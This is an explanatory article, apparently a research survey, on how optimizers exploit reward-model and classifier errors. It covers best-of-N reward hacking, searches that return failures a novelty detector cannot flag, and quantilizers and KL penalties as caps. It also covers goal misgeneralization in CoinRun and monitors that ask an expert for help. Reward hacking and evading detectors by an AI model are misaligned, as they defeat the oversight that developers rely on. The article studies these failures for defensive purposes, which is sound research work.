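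These replies concern how close the errors are to a given starting point. An optimizer seeking high scores usually doesn't have to stay near one, so it can also exploit distant errors if it can find them.

### Errors among realistic images

If real images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, some errors might lie on it too. To test this on data whose manifold they knew exactly, Stutz and colleagues generated images by shifting, stretching and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts.

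When a standard search changed pixels directly, it moved off the surface at almost a right angle. The point on the surface closest to the altered image was nearly always the original image. This is encouraging for novelty detection, because a detector given the surface could flag such inputs.

Stutz and colleagues then searched over the settings that generate a letter, such as its rotation, instead of over pixels. Every candidate was therefore a properly generated letter. The search still found errors, although they were significantly harder to find. For handwritten characters and clothing, where the true surface is unknown, the researchers approximated it with generative models. The errors included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. Because the generative models were imperfect, some of these images may not lie exactly on the true surface.

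As training data grew and test error fell, searches along the surface succeeded less often. Stutz and colleagues conclude that these failures are ordinary generalization errors. The pixel search's success, by contrast, barely depended on test error. More training data and a novelty detector might therefore complement each other, with the data reducing errors on familiar-looking inputs and the detector catching unfamiliar ones.

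However, the amount of data required can be enormous. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) tested networks on points from two separate regions of space, each with uniform density. Networks with over 99% accuracy had an error near almost every correctly classified point until the training set reached a critical size. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised that size almost 100-fold, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough.

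Madan and colleagues also rendered half a million images of three-dimensional objects, choosing the camera position and lighting at random from fixed ranges. Every setting within the ranges was equally likely, so they could search without leaving the training distribution. Small changes to the camera settings caused errors on 71% of correctly classified images, with an average change in camera position of 1.83%. Lighting changes caused errors on 42%. The networks classified only 58% to 82% of new images of the same objects correctly, so these errors are less surprising than the ones found on the spheres.

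### A genuine sample can still be a selected failure

Best-of-N sampling produces familiar failures without any geometry. Every candidate is a genuine draw from the reference model, so the system never returns an answer that the model couldn't have written by itself. Suppose the model writes a certain kind of bad answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it above everything else. A service that draws one answer for each of a million prompts a day will return about one such failure daily. If it draws 1,000 answers per prompt and returns the one with the highest score, the chance of a failure on each prompt is

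1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%

and the service returns about 1,000 failures a day.

An alarm that flags low-probability answers may miss a rare kind of answer, because each answer of that kind can be as probable as any other. Every long answer is extremely improbable. If a model gives each of 200 words a 30% chance, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. An answer with a convincing false citation could be as probable as an honest answer of the same length, even if only one answer in a million contains such a citation.

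*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats it as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. In the paper's Gaussian case, reward hacking can occur when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely.

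Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. The correct answers' scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the incorrect answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Then 79% of answers that score about 3 are correct, but only 6% of those that score about 6 are. The top answer in a small pool will usually score about 3. But about one answer in 1,450 scores 6 or more, so the top answer among several thousand will usually score at least 6 and is probably wrong.

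Hard prompts are especially risky because few candidates are good. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) shows that for a fixed number of good candidates, drawing more samples can only increase the chance of accepting a bad one.

### Searching among the inputs that pass

Adding a detector changes which failures the search can return. With a reward r, a novelty score s and an alarm threshold τ, the problem becomes

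maximize r(x) subject to s(x) ≤ τ

Every input this search returns has passed the detector, so the detector's recall on the failures among them is zero, whatever its recall on a test set. Suppose a reward model overrates 10,000 kinds of answers and the detector catches 9,999 of them. A thorough search will return an answer of the remaining kind if the reward model scores it above every good answer.

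Average recall is not very informative here because it counts failures by how often they occur in the test set, while the search selects them by score. It does matter when the search is just random sampling. Suppose 1% of candidates are overrated failures and the detector catches 99% of them. In a pool of 100 candidates, the detector lowers the chance that at least one failure is available for selection from 63% to about 1%. The search then needs about 100 times as many candidates, or 10,000, to bring that chance back to 63%. A search that learns from its scores may need much less extra effort. When Hein and colleagues used a search to alter random noise to raise a classifier's confidence, the softmax detector's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.04.

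This argument assumes a thorough search, but real optimizers often stop well short of one. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, measured how many severe failures ordinary training finds. Like Coste and colleagues, they trained smaller reward models on the choices of a large gold one. They counted an answer as a severe failure if, relative to the starting policy's answers, the smaller model scored it above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average.

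When ordinary reinforcement learning ran for three times as many steps as gave the best results, it produced severe failures on 2.9% of training prompts and 1.3% of test prompts. A policy trained specifically to produce answers that one reward model scored high and another scored low succeeded on 93% of training prompts and 100% of test prompts, with four attempts per prompt. So severe failures existed for nearly every prompt, but ordinary training rarely found them. A stronger optimizer might find more, as larger policies did when Pan and colleagues trained them on flawed rewards.

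The errors that remain may also be too small to matter. In the reweighting formula with β = 0.3, overrating an answer by 3 points multiplies its relative weight by about 22,000, but overrating it by 0.3 points multiplies it by only 2.7. If one answer in 10,000 were overrated by 0.3 points, such answers would still be very rare after training. A detector that caught only the large errors could then be good enough, provided those errors were on unfamiliar inputs. That was not the case on the spheres, where the network was wrong about every point in one two-dimensional slice of the outer sphere.

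Finally, developers may keep the detector separate from the search, never using its alarm in training or to choose between runs. The search then doesn't favor policies that avoid the alarm. This preserves a detector that works on the failures the optimizer would find anyway, but it doesn't help if those failures already look familiar.

### Detecting failures is nearly as hard as avoiding them

For classifiers, building a detector that withstands every search is only slightly easier than building a model that is always right, at least if computing time is unlimited. Tramèr (2022) proves this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

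The theorem concerns a classifier that may reject an input instead of labeling it. Call it robust around an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Tramèr uses it to build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is right about every input within ε/2 of x. The new classifier receives an altered image y and works as follows:

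1. If the original classifier accepts y, use its label. The label is right because y is within ε of x.
2. If it rejects y, look for any input z within ε/2 of y that it accepts, and use the label of z.

The second step always finds an accepted input z, because x itself is within ε/2 of y and the original classifier accepts it. The label of z is also correct. z is within ε/2 of y, and y is within ε/2 of x, so z is within ε of x, where every accepted input has the correct label.

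Searching for z can take an impractical amount of computation, so the construction doesn't give developers a usable classifier. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. A very good detector would therefore imply a surprising advance in classification.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors for images. For 12, the reported results implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier achieved 30%. Results for the Mahalanobis detector of Kimin Lee and colleagues implied at least 81%, compared with 59% for the best known classifier. Another detector's results on handwritten digits covered changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest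 digit of a different class, so a search could have defeated it by turning one digit into another.

These 12 results are more likely to reflect weak evaluations than real breakthroughs, though the theorem doesn't prove them wrong. Most of the evaluations used fixed searches that took no account of the detector, and searches adapted to particular detectors have since defeated many of them. Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. In one comparison, a detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37%, and a classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at half the distance.

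The theorem applies to reward models only by analogy. It assumes that every input near x has the same correct label, but a reward model outputs a number, and a policy can write an entirely different answer. The theorem is still a reason to be cautious about any detector that seems to solve a problem that the model it guards can't solve.

### How often the failures are unfamiliar

Recent experiments on language models, including those by Miao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, have mostly found that some detector flags reward-hacked answers as unusual. Huang and colleagues, however, compared only eight exploiting answers with eight normal ones in each group. Bukharin and colleagues found that leading reward models failed on answers that included some with no punctuation and some with random text in the middle, which a person would also notice.

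These results don't show how common unfamiliar failures are, because the methods were biased toward finding them. The labels in the InfoRM experiments favored conspicuous hacks. Bukharin and colleagues rewarded their search for making two reward models disagree, and they also used disagreement as their measure of unfamiliarity. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 on the answers this search found, but −0.05 on ordinary answers from the starting model, so disagreement was almost useless for telling good familiar answers from bad ones.

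Failures on unfamiliar inputs may also be easier to fix. Bukharin and colleagues' search no longer succeeded after two rounds of adding about 1,000 of the discovered failures to a reward model's training data. Madan and colleagues added 20,000 errors from inside the training distribution to 100,000 training points, but the new network was as vulnerable as the old one. They explain that such errors amount to slightly more data of the same kind. The two tasks are very different, so the contrast is only suggestive.

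The clearest evidence of an optimizer amplifying a familiar failure comes from robotics. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has succeeded. Before this training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of runs and the upper one in 14.1%. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate hardly changed.

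The same reweighting formula explains why both rates rose. As an illustration, if Robometer gave both successes and wrong-drawer runs a score of 0.8 and every other run 0.2, then with β = 1, successes would rise from their starting rate of 17% to about 25% and wrong-drawer runs from 14% to about 20%. Runs in which the robot achieves little would become less common. A failure can become more common without outscoring success, as long as it outscores the average run that it can replace. Robometer's actual scores separated successes from all failures with an AUROC of 0.85, but from wrong-drawer failures with an AUROC of only 0.54.

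If a novelty detector treats the starting policy's behavior as familiar, it can't catch this failure without also flagging about one in seven of that policy's runs. Tracking KL divergence from the starting policy wouldn't help much either, because it was about the same for policies whose rewards did not amplify the failure. However, both measurements use the starting policy as the reference. Wrong-drawer videos could still have been unusual in Robometer's training data, and a detector fitted to that data might then have flagged them.

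The failure also occurred on a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer rate rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer. A second reward model produced the same effect in simulation.

Instead of detecting novelty, Luo and colleagues check the reward before training. They sort the starting policy's runs by outcome and see whether any kind of failure scores higher than the runs it would replace. In a task where a robot stacks colored cubes, they used this check to predict which of three arrangements would lead to reward hacking. Training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not raise it in the other two. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies where they applied it. But someone has to identify the kind of failure in advance, and the starting policy has to produce it often enough to measure. The check would probably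 miss a failure that occurs once in a million runs.

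## Limiting or correcting for the shift when the optimizer is known

A novelty detector has to infer from the inputs alone that something has changed. That may be the only option when the change comes from fog or a failing sensor, but developers usually build the optimizer themselves, so they often know what distribution it samples from. For a language model, they can calculate the shift for each answer. The starting model π₀ and the trained policy π both assign every answer a probability, and the ratio π/π₀ is the factor by which training has multiplied the answer's probability. Developers can use these ratios to correct an error estimate made on old data, or cap them so that the shift never gets large.

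### Designs that score well on only one predictor

Drug and protein designers have long faced this problem. Laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so designers fit a predictor to past results and use a search algorithm to propose new molecules with high predicted scores.

Renz et al. (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, checked such searches with control predictors, models whose scores the search never uses. They split three public datasets in half, each containing molecules labeled as active or inactive against one protein. A model trained on one half guided the search. One control predictor was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and another on the other half. As the search ran, the guiding model's scores kept climbing, while the control scores leveled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz et al. concluded that the search was exploiting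 quirks of one model and its data. They suggested stopping when the control scores stop rising, although this requires setting aside data that could have improved the guiding model.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced the gap but explained it differently. They held out a tenth of each dataset and found that the predictors already disagreed about these ordinary molecules. In one dataset, the held-out molecules that the guiding model scored highest, at 0.5 to 0.6, scored less than 0.2 on the control predictor trained on the other half. A search that merely found more molecules of this kind would produce a similar gap. The disagreement isn't surprising, because each dataset had fewer than 850 molecules and one had only 40 active ones.

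When Langevin and colleagues built two tasks on which the predictors agreed from the start, the gap mostly disappeared. They also started these searches from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample from a large chemical database, so part of the improvement may come from staying closer to the training data. Even when the predictors agreed, some of the designed molecules had chains of sulfur atoms and repeated rings that made them useless as drugs, and the control predictors didn't detect the problem. Ensembles have the same weakness when their members share an error.

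### Reweighting past errors

Developers can still use a predictor's past errors to judge how far to trust it on new designs, if they account for how the search changes the mix of inputs. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this change feedback covariate shift. In protein design, the relationship between a protein's sequence and its fitness (how well it does the desired job) stays the same, but a model trained on past proteins determines which ones the team makes next.

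Their method extends conformal prediction, which turns any model's predictions into intervals with a guaranteed success rate. In the ordinary version, developers measure the model's errors on calibration examples that it wasn't trained on and find the threshold that about 90% of the errors don't exceed. If a new example comes from the same distribution, the prediction plus or minus that threshold contains the true value at least 90% of the time.

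For a designed protein, each calibration example x instead gets a weight

w(x) = probability that the design algorithm proposes x / probability of x in the original data

In many design projects, developers know both probabilities. The original proteins often come from a laboratory procedure that mutates sequences at random in a known way. The design algorithms that Fannjiang and colleagues tested sample sequences with probability exactly or approximately proportional to exp(λ · prediction). When the original data are spread evenly over the sequences, this is the RLHF reweighting formula with λ in place of 1/β.

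Suppose the model gives low predictions for 95 of 100 calibration proteins, with errors up to 0.2, and high predictions for the other five, with errors of 1. The new design also has a high prediction. The method gives it a weight too and, because its error is unknown, allows for that error being unlimited.

| How strongly the algorithm favors high predictions | Weight on the 95 | Weight on the 5 | Weight on the new design | 90% interval |
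|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 94% | 5% | 1% | ±0.2 at most |
| 20 times | 44% | 47% | 9% | ±1 |
| 40 times | 28% | 60% | 12% | Unlimited |

The interval becomes unbounded when the design's own weight exceeds 10% of the total, which happens when too few calibration examples resemble what the algorithm now proposes. An unbounded interval therefore serves as a kind of novelty detector, which developers calculate from the optimizer instead of estimating from the inputs.

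When data are scarce, developers may not be able to spare any for calibration. Reusing the training data creates a difficulty, because the algorithm may have proposed the design precisely because of random errors in those data. Fannjiang and colleagues deal with this by letting each training protein trade places with the design:

1. Assume that the design has some fitness y.
2. Leave out one training protein, add the design with fitness y, and refit the model.
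3. Record the refitted model's error on the protein left out. Calculate its weight from the chance that the design algorithm, using the refitted model, would have proposed it.
4. Do this for every training protein, and find the weighted 90% mark of the errors, including the original model's error on the design.
5. Keep y in the interval if the error on the design is no larger than that mark, and repeat with other values of y.

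With 96 training proteins and 111 values of y, this would take more than 10,000 fits. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, needs only 97 because its predictions change linearly with y.

Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the interval contains the true fitness at least 90% of the time, for any predictor and any amount of data. The design algorithm can use the data in an arbitrarily complicated way, as long as it doesn't depend on the order of the data and proposes only sequences the original distribution could have produced.

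### Tests on proteins

Two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions provided a good test because experimenters had already measured all 8,192 combinations of those differences. Fannjiang and colleagues trained models on 96, 192 or 384 of these combinations, sampled designs, and repeated each setting 2,000 times. Most random combinations had a blue brightness below 0.5, while many designs at λ = 4 or higher reached about 1.5.

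The intervals contained the true brightness at most 92.4% of the time, so they were hardly wider than the 90% target required. Many were still too wide to be useful. At λ = 6, with 96 or 192 training proteins, many covered the entire range of measured brightness.

A larger test used more than 8.5 million sequences of a shell protein from a virus used in gene therapy. Coverage stayed very close to 90% at all seven values of λ. The share of designs with infinite intervals was near zero up to λ = 4 but rose above 17% at λ = 7. Fannjiang and colleagues judged λ = 4 or 5 a reasonable compromise.

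The intervals can help developers decide how hard to optimize. For red brightness in the fluorescent proteins, predictions kept improving as λ increased, but beyond λ = 2, fewer designs had an interval entirely above the brightness of a natural protein.

The guarantee holds on average over training sets, designs and measurements, not for the worst design in particular. Intervals that are right 90% of the time could still be wrong for all of the most promising 10% of designs. If a team generates 1,000 designs and makes only the one with the highest prediction, that selection is another round of optimization, which the weights don't account for. The team could treat the selection as part of the design algorithm, but then hardly any calibration proteins would resemble the chosen design, and the interval would probably be infinite.

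The same problem limits the method for language models. If training has moved a policy 10 nats from its starting model, it has made the policy's typical answer about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times more likely. A 90% interval needs the equivalent of at least nine comparable calibration examples, so people would have to judge roughly 200,000 of the starting model's answers.

### Quantilizers

Capping the shift in advance requires less data. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes a method that Jessica Taylor proposed, called quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, a system could draw 1,000 answers from a language model, keep the ten with the highest rewards and return one of those at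 random.

The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q, so for any action a

P(a) ≤ base probability of a / q

Any kind of failure therefore becomes at most 1/q times as common. At q = 0.01, a failure that the base model produces once in a million answers occurs at most once in 10,000. This limit holds however much the reward model overrates the failure, whereas an ideal maximizer might produce it every time.

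The bound holds even if nobody identified the failure beforehand and the failure looks familiar. It makes ordinary testing more informative. If people check 3,000 random answers from the base model and find no serious failures, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's failure rate is at most ten times the base model's, so it is then below 1%.

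Best-of-N sampling has a similar bound, because it can only select an answer it has drawn, and an answer is at most N times as likely to appear in N draws as in one. A quantilizer gets more reward for the same bound. If no answer can become more than 100 times as likely, the quantilizer's average answer is at the 99.5th percentile of reward, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100.

The bound also limits improvement. With q = 0.01, a brilliant proof that the base model writes once in a million attempts will appear at most once in 10,000. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic about language models, where the sampling version is easy to build, although this version needs a base model that already produces good answers fairly often.

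### When the cap is useful

*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) analyzes what quantilizers can guarantee. An action's true value is its explicit reward plus a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part can only be a loss, and that loss averages at most k under the base distribution, then a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average reward minus k/q. The table gives an example with k = 0.01 and Gaussian rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

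| q | Average reward | Largest possible average hidden loss | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| 0.02 | 2.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher reward under the same limit on hidden loss. By contrast, an agent that maximizes reward plus a bonus for probable actions may always choose the same action, and if that action has a large hidden loss, the agent incurs it every time.

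The result changes if hidden effects can also be good. Suppose 1% of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and another 1% have a hidden loss of 1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might choose only from the harmful 1%. Carey points out that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitating the base distribution keeps a guarantee. He thinks actions with complex long-term consequences may have such effects.

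Repeated decisions cause another problem because the factors multiply. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions become 10¹⁰ times as likely. If losses add up over the steps and earlier choices don't affect later steps, this is harmless, because the expected loss at each step is still at most ten times the base level. But if a loss requires a particular combination of steps, the expected loss can be far larger. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions by assuming that each step has its own hidden penalty, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. For a language model, the simplest solution is to apply the cap to whole answers instead of single words.

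### What a small KL divergence allows

The KL penalty in RLHF is also meant to keep the policy π close to its starting model π₀. It limits the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own answers, but it doesn't limit the ratio π/π₀ for each answer. A policy can therefore make some answers enormously more common while adding little to the penalty, if those answers are still rare.

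Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can defeat the penalty completely when the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

To see why, pick a high reward t and a target gain c. Let the policy give answers with rewards above t with probability c/t, and otherwise answer as the starting model does. The rare answers add at least (c/t) · t = c to the average reward, while the KL divergence is about

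(c/t) · log[(c/t) / F(t)]

where F(t) is the starting model's chance of a reward above t. With heavy tails, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks toward zero as t increases. The table shows the KL divergence, in nats, for a gain of about 10 or more under three invented reward distributions.

| Reward level t | How often the policy exceeds it | Heavy tail, F(t) = t⁻³ | Exponential tail, F(t) = e⁻ᵗ | Gaussian |
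|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | 50,000 |

With the heavy tail, the policy has made the highest-reward answers a billion times as common with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats. If those rewards come from errors in the reward model, the policy is no better in quality, because 99.9% of its answers are essentially the same as before. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this outcome, in which the average reward grows without limit but average quality ends up no higher than the starting model's.

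A quantilizer would prevent this, because it limits each ratio. Another option is to penalize the χ² divergence, which averages π/π₀ itself instead of its logarithm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* lists several training methods that use this penalty. In the table's last row, the χ² divergence for the heavy tail would be about a million, so a penalty on it would rule out the policy.

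The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing. They are more concerned about systems that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some RLHF systems do. A policy can then raise its reward by making its hacks more extreme, and stay on target by making them rarer or by letting its ordinary answers get worse. When the hacks already have huge rewards, making them rarer sacrifices a lot of reward, so the policy loses less by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

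### When a KL penalty works

When rewards are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits the gain in average reward. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of d nats can raise the average by at most √(2d), so 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.2. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed distribution, the largest possible gain approaches zero as the KL divergence does. They also prove that if errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then gradually removing the KL penalty makes average quality rise without limit.

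Whether the error is independent of quality matters a great deal here. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The reward equals quality, except that middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, also get a random error with standard deviation 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet among answers with rewards above 6, middling ones outnumber those with quality above 6 by more than a million to one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of this general kind explains why researchers see overoptimization even with light-tailed reward models.

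Their measurements did suggest light tails. They used Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the rewards were roughly Gaussian. The distribution of rewards for 30,000 sequences of random tokens was less clear. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high rewards. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting model, and its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. With the same KL divergence, a policy could answer every prompt from the best 1 in 630,000 of the starting model's answers. These hacks therefore added little reward for their KL divergence, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and the two reward models tested are small by current standards.

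Developers can also rule out heavy tails by setting upper and lower limits on the reward. This is risky when extreme outcomes can really happen. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its reward stopped falling at some point.

### Choosing how hard to select

All these caps have a setting, such as q or β, that someone must choose. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes an algorithm called HedgeTune for choosing it when a system selects among sampled answers. Developers first collect a set of answers with both proxy rewards and true ones, which might come from a much larger model that is too expensive for everyday use. They convert each proxy reward to a percentile u between 0 and 1. The average quality under best-of-N is then

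∫ quality(u) · N · uᴺ⁻¹ du

and HedgeTune looks for the N at which this stops rising. Suppose that quality equals u up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it. Average quality is 0.45 with one sample and peaks at 0.62 with four. With 50 samples it is only 0.07, because the top answer nearly always comes from the bad 5%.

The same algorithm tunes a softer rule, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ · score) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. One experiment made the proxy reward wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 candidates, the tuned soft rule already achieved 10% more true reward than best-of-N. In experiments where the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

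Another variant draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of others and returns the best. It comes within 0.007 nats of the lowest KL divergence possible for the same average reward percentile. Developers could therefore use it to see roughly what RLHF would do at different penalty strengths without training a new policy for each.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that average quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose answers are good only if their proxy reward is between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.9999th. Best-of-N then has a 70% chance of returning a good answer with 20 samples, 0.1% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with ten million. The conclusion does hold for best-of-N if quality rises and then falls as the proxy reward increases, which may be the usual pattern.

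Rare failures are a more practical concern. If one answer in 10,000 is badly overrated, there is a 90% chance that a calibration set of 1,000 answers contains none, and HedgeTune may then recommend selection that is much too strong. A cap on N would still limit the damage. If N is at most 20, no more than 0.2% of the returned answers can be badly overrated in this way.

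## Watching for novelty in deployed agents and language models

Developers can cap or correct for a shift only if they know which distribution the optimizer samples from. They usually don't know this once a system is in use, because users and the outside world supply many of its inputs. A monitor then has to look for novelty in the inputs themselves. Researchers have tested such monitors on agents that play video games and on conversations with language models.

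### An agent that runs past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, jumps over gaps, avoids monsters and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got through the levels skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the wall. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

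The training levels fit both "get the coin" and "go to the right wall", much as the army's photographs in the tank parable fit both "tank type" and "brightness". Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but to make that change, a developer would have to know in advance that the coin's position mattered.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a detector could flag the moved coin and make the agent ask for help. They trained one agent on the original levels and another, the "expert", on levels with moved coins, to stand in for a human supervisor. At each time step, the first agent acted by itself unless the detector raised an alarm, in which case it took the expert's action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent got the coin for a given rate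 of asking.

Five of the detectors used the agent's action probabilities or the logits behind them. They raised an alarm when the highest probability or logit was low, when the probability or logit of the chosen action was low, or when the probabilities were spread widely across actions. Two others used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map ordinary inputs into a small sphere and scores new inputs by their distance from the sphere's center. One took the game's images as input, and the other took the agent's internal features.

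The agent collected more coins with any of the seven detectors than it did without help. An agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step, also did better than one without help. It did significantly better than all five detectors based on action probabilities, and about as well as the Deep SVDD versions.

The detectors based on action probabilities mostly raised alarms at the right wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when the agent met the coin in the middle of a level. Random requests for help came throughout the level, so some were early enough for the expert to steer the agent to the coin.

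Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from the agent's behavior on the original levels. A threshold that would flag 20% of steps on those levels flagged close to 20% of steps with the coin moved, so moving the coin seems to have made the agent hardly any less sure of its actions overall.

### Why the detectors missed the coin

The coin takes up only a few pixels, while the background, the ground and the monsters change from level to level. An image-based detector has to find a small important change among much larger harmless ones. Each part of the scene is also familiar, since every training level had a coin in it, and only the coin's position is new.

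To test whether the agent's features contained the information a detector would need, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies directly on levels with moved coins. These policies only decided when to hand over to the expert. Both did far better than any of the detectors, so better timing of the handovers could improve performance considerably.

| What the policy could use | Asked for help with the coin present | Asked for help with the coin absent |
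|---|---|---|
| Game images | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that used images asked for help when the coin appeared. The policy that used the agent's features asked near ledges instead, where the coin often was and where the agent had to choose how to jump. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features didn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the policy might have settled on ledges even if the features had contained a weak trace of the coin. But the explanation is plausible, because the wall predicted the reward as well as the coin did during training, so the agent could succeed without representing both. Li and colleagues' classifier similarly confused dogs with cats because its training had never required it to tell them apart.

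Pavel Czempin and colleagues, including Plaut, have since repeated the experiment, but with the expert taking over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarized the results while their paper was still under submission. Two simple methods did best. One asks for help when the highest action probability is low, and the other asks with a fixed probability at each step, whatever is on the screen. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over to the expert.

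Asking for help with a fixed probability at each step works because a level ends when the agent gets the coin. If the probability is 0.5%, an agent that finishes in 100 steps has a 39% chance of having asked, while one that is still wandering after 500 steps has a 92% chance. So help goes mostly to failing agents, even though the rule doesn't detect anything about the scene.

The alarm based on the highest action probability did worse than random requests for help in the earlier experiment. It probably did better here because the handover was longer. An expert who takes over at the wall can walk back to the coin, so a late alarm does little harm. Plaut points out that asking for help at a fixed rate works only because running to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. He suggests a version in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal. In that version, an alarm at the wall would come too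 late.

The ensemble probably did poorly because its members misgeneralized in the same way. In the original study, Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained from different random seeds consistently did this. If every member of an ensemble has learned to run right, the members won't disagree when they pass a coin.

### Faults in sensors and controls

Some other changes are much easier to detect. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of fault in LunarLander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Several detectors accurately identified disturbed sensor readings and sudden switches between regimes. Delayed readings and faults that changed what the agent's actions did remained difficult to detect.

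A delayed reading looks normal because it was correct a moment earlier. A detector has to check whether each reading follows from the previous one and the action taken to catch the delay. Some detectors in the comparison make this kind of check, so the difficulty isn't only due to other detectors ignoring actions.

Mittag and colleagues tested faults in actions and dynamics in a live simulation, because an agent's actions affect its later inputs. But they added sensor faults to recordings of normal flights, so the agent never reacted to the false readings. A deployed agent would react and could steer itself into states that are easier or harder to recognize. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for the wider problem of deciding when to hand over control to an expert, where the agent does not interact with the expert during training.

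### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

Language model developers often use a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. It learns from labeled examples, so it may miss kinds of failure that the examples don't include. This is hard to test on existing guard models, because their training data are so broad that researchers would first have to discover several new kinds of failure.

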